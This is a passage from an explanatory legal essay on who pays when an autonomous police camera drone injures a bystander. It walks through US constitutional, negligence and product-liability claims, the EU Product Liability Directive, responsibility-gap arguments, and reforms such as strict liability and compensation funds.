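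Real claimants also sue many parties at once. *Mother sues Orlando after holiday drone show injures child* (DroneDJ, 2025) reports that a mother sued the city and four companies after a show drone hit her seven-year-old son in Orlando in 2024. In another case reported by DroneDJ, a woman says a drone struck her on a fourth-floor balcony during New York's 2023 Independence Day show. She sued the city, Macy's, producers, broadcasters and the unnamed people who flew the drones. Merson Law, a law firm, describes a suit by a cyclist who alleges that a New York City employee flew a drone into his eye.

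Police drones fail too, although none of these cases involved one. sUAS News's *Drone as first responder?* (2026) reports that a New York police Skydio drone fell near a World Cup fan zone on 30 June 2026 and its battery caught fire on the pavement.

### Why a constitutional claim would probably fail

People injured by American police often sue under Section 1983, a federal law that allows claims against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights. Ana would have to argue that the drone "seized" her unreasonably, in breach of the Fourth Amendment.

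In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), a man in a stolen car died when he crashed into a lorry that police had allegedly parked across a dark road behind a bend. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a seizure, because police had put the lorry there to stop him. But the Court said that if a parked police car slipped its brake and pinned a passer-by against a wall, that would probably be a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) and not a violation of the Fourth Amendment. Ana's case looks much more like that of the police car that slipped its brake.

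*Torres v. Madrid* (2021) doesn't help her either. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that officers seized a woman when they shot her, even though she drove away, but it added that "accidental force will not qualify". The test is whether the officers' conduct objectively shows an intent to restrain, and a drone descending for a better picture doesn't show that intent.

Intent is easiest to prove when a person steers the robot, as in Dallas, but a robot's autonomy doesn't by itself defeat a claim. Nobody was driving the lorry in *Brower* when the car hit it. If police deployed a patrol robot to block people who run, and it blocked someone, a court could well find a seizure even though no officer chose the moment. The Court also said that police can seize the wrong person, so they couldn't escape liability just because their robot had misidentified the person it pinned. Ana's claim is harder because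 the police weren't trying to restrain anybody on the balcony. She could try a separate constitutional claim for conduct that "shocks the conscience", but ordinary carelessness doesn't meet that standard.

### Qualified immunity and the city's own policy

Even if Ana could prove a seizure, Cole and Reyes could claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

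Courts often require a very similar earlier case. In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), a police sergeant used a painful wristlock to remove a protester from a sit-in at Vermont's capitol, and she alleged permanent injuries. An appeals court allowed her claim because it had already considered wristlocks on passive protesters in an earlier case. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in March because the earlier case hadn't held the wristlocks unlawful and didn't define the right with a "high degree of specificity". Three justices dissented, arguing that the majority was in effect demanding identical facts.

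This is a particular problem for people injured by robots. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in which earlier law barred officers from releasing a police dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the court held that this didn't clearly protect a man sitting with his arms raised. If courts can distinguish cases on that basis, police lawyers will argue that a new sensor or a new kind of drone also sets a case apart from earlier ones.

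Qualified immunity doesn't defeat every claim. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to block an excessive-force suit against a former Los Angeles officer who had fatally shot a man who had a knife, as *Supreme Court Says Former Los Angeles Police Officer May be Sued* (2026) reports. But familiar kinds of claims are more likely to overcome immunity than new ones, and claims over police shootings are among the most familiar.

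Cities don't have qualified immunity, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Monell* (1978) limits Section 1983 claims against them. A city can be sued for its own policy or custom, but not merely because it employs someone who did wrong. In *Oklahoma City v. Tuttle* (1985), the Court held that one officer's bad shooting wasn't enough to prove such a policy.

Reyes's four-drone limit could count as city policy if Reyes had the final say on drone operations. Even then, the city would be liable under Section 1983 only if the policy caused a constitutional violation, and there was no violation if the drone didn't seize Ana.

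Different rules would apply if a federal agency had flown the drone, because Section 1983 covers state and local officials. Claims against federal agents depend largely on a 1971 ruling that the Supreme Court was reconsidering in November, according to Police1's *Supreme Court weighs limits on lawsuits against federal law enforcement officers* (2026).

### Negligence claims in state courts

Ana has a better claim under state negligence law, which doesn't require intent. She has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. State law also generally makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness at work, a rule the Supreme Court rejected for federal civil rights claims in *Monell*.

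Cole missed a warning, but the warning lasted four seconds and Cole had three other drones to watch. A jury might decide that a reasonable pilot would have missed it too. Reyes's decision probably did more to cause the injury, but many states protect officials when they make policy choices, so that juries don't set police budgets. California's courts grant immunity for basic policy decisions but not for carelessness in carrying them out. Reyes would call the four-drone limit a policy decision, and a judge might agree.

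That could also defeat the claim against the city. In California, a city is not liable for its own negligence unless a statute makes it liable. It is liable for an employee's negligence, but not if that employee is immune. If Cole acted reasonably and Reyes is immune, Ana might get nothing from the city, even though its drone hit her.

Texas law allows negligence claims over a city's use of motor-driven equipment, which should include a drone, but it limits damages against a city to $250,000 per person, an eighth of Ana's losses. Texas also has an exception for employees responding to emergency calls. If it applied to a drone flight, she would have to show that somebody broke the rules for emergency responses or, where no such rules existed, was reckless.

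In both states Ana would normally have to notify the city of her claim within six months, perhaps before she had seen the drone's log. Massachusetts's H.5444 includes a right to sue, but that right wouldn't cover her accident.

### Suing the maker and the software supplier

Immunity for police doesn't normally protect the companies that supply them. Isaacs and colleagues therefore expect lawsuits to focus on vendors, and think these lawsuits could make some products commercially unviable for a time.

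American product liability law lets injured bystanders sue over a defective product they didn't buy. Many courts decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Ana's expert could run the drone's video through the previous version of the software. If the old version detected her and the new one didn't, the maker would struggle to argue that a safer design was impossible. Ana could also claim that the maker should have warned police about windows.

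The supplier might argue that software is a service, not a product, and American courts have disagreed on this. The argument is weaker for code installed in a drone than for a dispatch program that runs on someone else's servers. The maker could blame Reyes for giving one pilot too many drones.

Isaacs and colleagues suggest dividing liability according to what went wrong:

- **The robot works as designed, but police use it for a harmful purpose.** Police should be liable. The vendor might be too, if it knew of a pattern of misuse and failed to add a lock that would have prevented it.
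- **Police give the robot a proper task and it malfunctions.** Courts might presume that the vendor was at fault unless the victim was careless. Police could still be liable for using the robot where a malfunction would be especially dangerous, such as a crowded station with a deep track.
- **The robot completes its task in a harmful way nobody expected.** If it caught a robber but injured bystanders during the chase, police and vendor might both be liable.

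Ana's accident belongs mainly under malfunction. The presumption against the vendor would adapt an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. The vendor could then use the robot's data to show that its software wasn't to blame. This seems right because the company that understands the software would have to explain it.

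They also suggest that greater autonomy in police robots should perhaps mean more liability for operators, because nobody has shown that robots judge suspicion or danger better than people. This reverses the usual thinking about self-driving cars, where more automation tends to shift liability from the driver to the manufacturer. It would discourage departments from automating too much, but it makes sense only if "operator" means the department. Cole didn't decide how much of the flight to automate and should not bear more liability for that decision.

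### The new European rules

If Ana's accident happened in the European Union, she would have a stronger claim against the maker. The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. It also treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The supplier of the faulty detection software could therefore be liable alongside the drone's maker. The maker would also be responsible for defects in updates under its control, even if the drone was safe when it left the factory.

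Proof is the other big change. If Ana presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
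- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use

The company can try to disprove the presumption. A drone flying into a woman on her balcony looks like an obvious malfunction, so Ana might not need to explain the software. In harder cases, a court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

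The presumption for withheld evidence may not help if the drone recorded almost nothing. The presumption for complex cases should partly make up for this, but a legal duty to keep a decision record would be more reliable.

The 1985 directive continues to govern products already on the market, so police could be flying drones covered by the old rules for years. The new directive also works through national laws, which EU countries must have in place by the same 9 December deadline. If a country is late, Ana generally couldn't enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they could, and she might be able to sue the state for the delay.

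The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not police who merely use the product. Claims against the police rest on national law, which varies widely. In Germany the state normally pays when an official culpably breaches a duty, and the victim can't sue the official personally. German aviation law, which counts drones as aircraft, also makes an aircraft's keeper liable for injuries, up to a limit, without proof of fault. Under that rule Ana should be able to recover from the police even if Cole and Reyes did nothing wrong. French courts have long compensated bystanders injured by police firearms without proof of fault, but they might not consider a camera drone dangerous enough for the same treatment.

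The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against organisations that use AI. Claimants could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems, and courts would sometimes have presumed that a breach of duty had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU law therefore gives no special help to someone who has to prove that a European police force used its software carelessly.

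### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people for what they could control and foresee. The maker of a machine that learns from data may be unable to predict its behaviour, and the operator may be unable to control it. Blaming either would then be unfair, but there is nobody else to blame.

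Ana's accident does not show a true gap, even though nobody told the software to ignore people in front of windows. The software learned to detect people from images, and too few of those images may have included glass. But the maker chose not to test the update near glass, and Reyes chose to give each pilot four drones. Both were ordinary decisions with foreseeable risks. Most accidents with today's police robots probably involve decisions like these, so investigators should look for them before concluding that a gap exists. A true gap would exist if the maker had tested thoroughly, Cole had been watching only one drone, and the software had still failed in a way no expert expected.

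Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people relate to automated systems, is concerned that blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how a human operator can be the only one to face criminal charges for a failure with several causes. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but charged the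 driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, so the blame wasn't entirely misplaced, but no one else was criminally charged.

The law can also give claimants a reason to blame the nearest human. In California, the claim over Reyes's decision may fail, so Ana's lawyer has a strong incentive to prove that Cole was careless in order to win damages from the city. Even if the lawyer sympathises with Cole, they may spend days in court attacking how Cole used those four seconds.

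One reply is that an institution can be held responsible for harm even if no guilty individual is found. Employers have paid for their workers' mistakes for centuries, and companies pay for defective products even when no employee was careless. The city chose to fly drones over people's homes, benefits from them and can spread the cost among its taxpayers. These are good reasons to make the city pay Ana, whoever was at fault.

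This reply addresses compensation but not punishment. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for harm a robot caused but nobody deserves to be punished. A payment from the city may not satisfy Ana, and it would be wrong to punish Cole just to make her feel better.

Another risk is that nobody in the institution cares about the payment. Isaacs and colleagues note that police departments usually pay on their officers' behalf, citing legal scholar Joanna Schwartz's finding that officers in large American departments personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money awarded in civil rights cases. Institutional liability will change little if a general city fund pays and Reyes never sees the bill. The payment should come at least partly from the police budget, and the department should have to explain publicly what it will change.

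### How five reforms would change Ana's case

| Reform | What would change for Ana | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the agency | She would have to prove only that the police drone injured her, and how badly | A damages cap could still leave most of her losses unpaid |
| Removal of immunity | She could challenge Reyes's four-drone limit | She would still have to prove carelessness |
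| Compulsory insurance | Money would be available if she won | It wouldn't decide who was liable |
| Vendor indemnity | The maker would repay the city if its software was at fault | She would still have to win against the city first |
| Independent investigator | She would learn about the update, the warning and the four-drone limit | A report doesn't pay her medical bills |

Strict liability would help the injured woman most. The city would pay her and could then argue with the maker over who should bear the cost, which is fairer than making her wait while they argue. Strict liability would also protect Cole, because the woman would no longer need to prove Cole was careless.

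It could also change the department's behaviour, but only if damages aren't capped too low. Suppose an extra pilot costs $100,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of an injury like Ana's from 8 to 2 percent. If the city has to pay the full $2 million for an injury, the extra pilot saves it an average of $120,000 a year, which is more than the pilot costs. If a cap limits the payment to $250,000, the average saving is only $15,000, and the city has a financial reason to keep one pilot on four drones.

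The main objection to strict liability is that a small town might give up its drones, including any that carry defibrillators. Compulsory insurance would reduce that risk by replacing a rare, ruinous bill with a regular premium. Insurers could also charge more to departments with tired pilots or untested software, though they would need far more accident data than anyone has now. A large city that pays its own claims would need to set money aside instead.

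Abolishing qualified immunity wouldn't help Ana, because her constitutional claim fails before a court considers immunity. The Policing Project's proposal on immunity covers only robots equipped to use force, so it wouldn't apply to the camera drone in her case. To help her, a state would have to remove the immunity that protects decisions like Reyes's. That might make captains more careful, or it might make them avoid written limits that a lawyer could later criticise.

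A city could demand indemnity from the vendor in the purchase contract, without waiting for a legislature to act. But a contract can also require the city to cover the vendor's losses, and a small department may not have the bargaining power to refuse. An indemnity from a start-up is worth little if the start-up goes bankrupt, so a city should also require the vendor to carry insurance.

An independent investigator would make the other reforms work better. Without one, the police and the maker could both focus on the four seconds when Cole looked away. The investigator should have the power to obtain the logs, test the software and question Reyes.

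Isaacs and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme, modelled on the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. Vendors and police departments would pay into a fund, and a special court would decide claims. Qualified immunity wouldn't apply, because the claim would be against the fund and not an officer. Regulators would set each product's levy based on its features, its safety mechanisms and past successful claims, so a maker of safer robots would pay less. Victims could still sue, but the fund would take account of any damages they won so that nobody was paid twice. As an alternative, Isaacs and colleagues suggest public insurance like the scheme that protects American bank deposits.

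The fund would suit Ana well, since she wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But it could be too small, because vaccine makers spread the cost over millions of doses and there are far fewer police robots. A levy of $300 a year on each of 10,000 drones would raise $3 million a year, enough to cover one and a half injuries like Ana's. The levy would have to be much higher, or the government would have to guarantee the fund in bad years.

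Isaacs and colleagues also want the fund to compensate violations of constitutional rights, which matters for people the robot never touches. Person B was not physically injured after the drone led officers to him in the car park. A strict liability law limited to physical injury and property damage would not compensate him. He would have to sue over the stop itself, and the officers could then claim qualified immunity.
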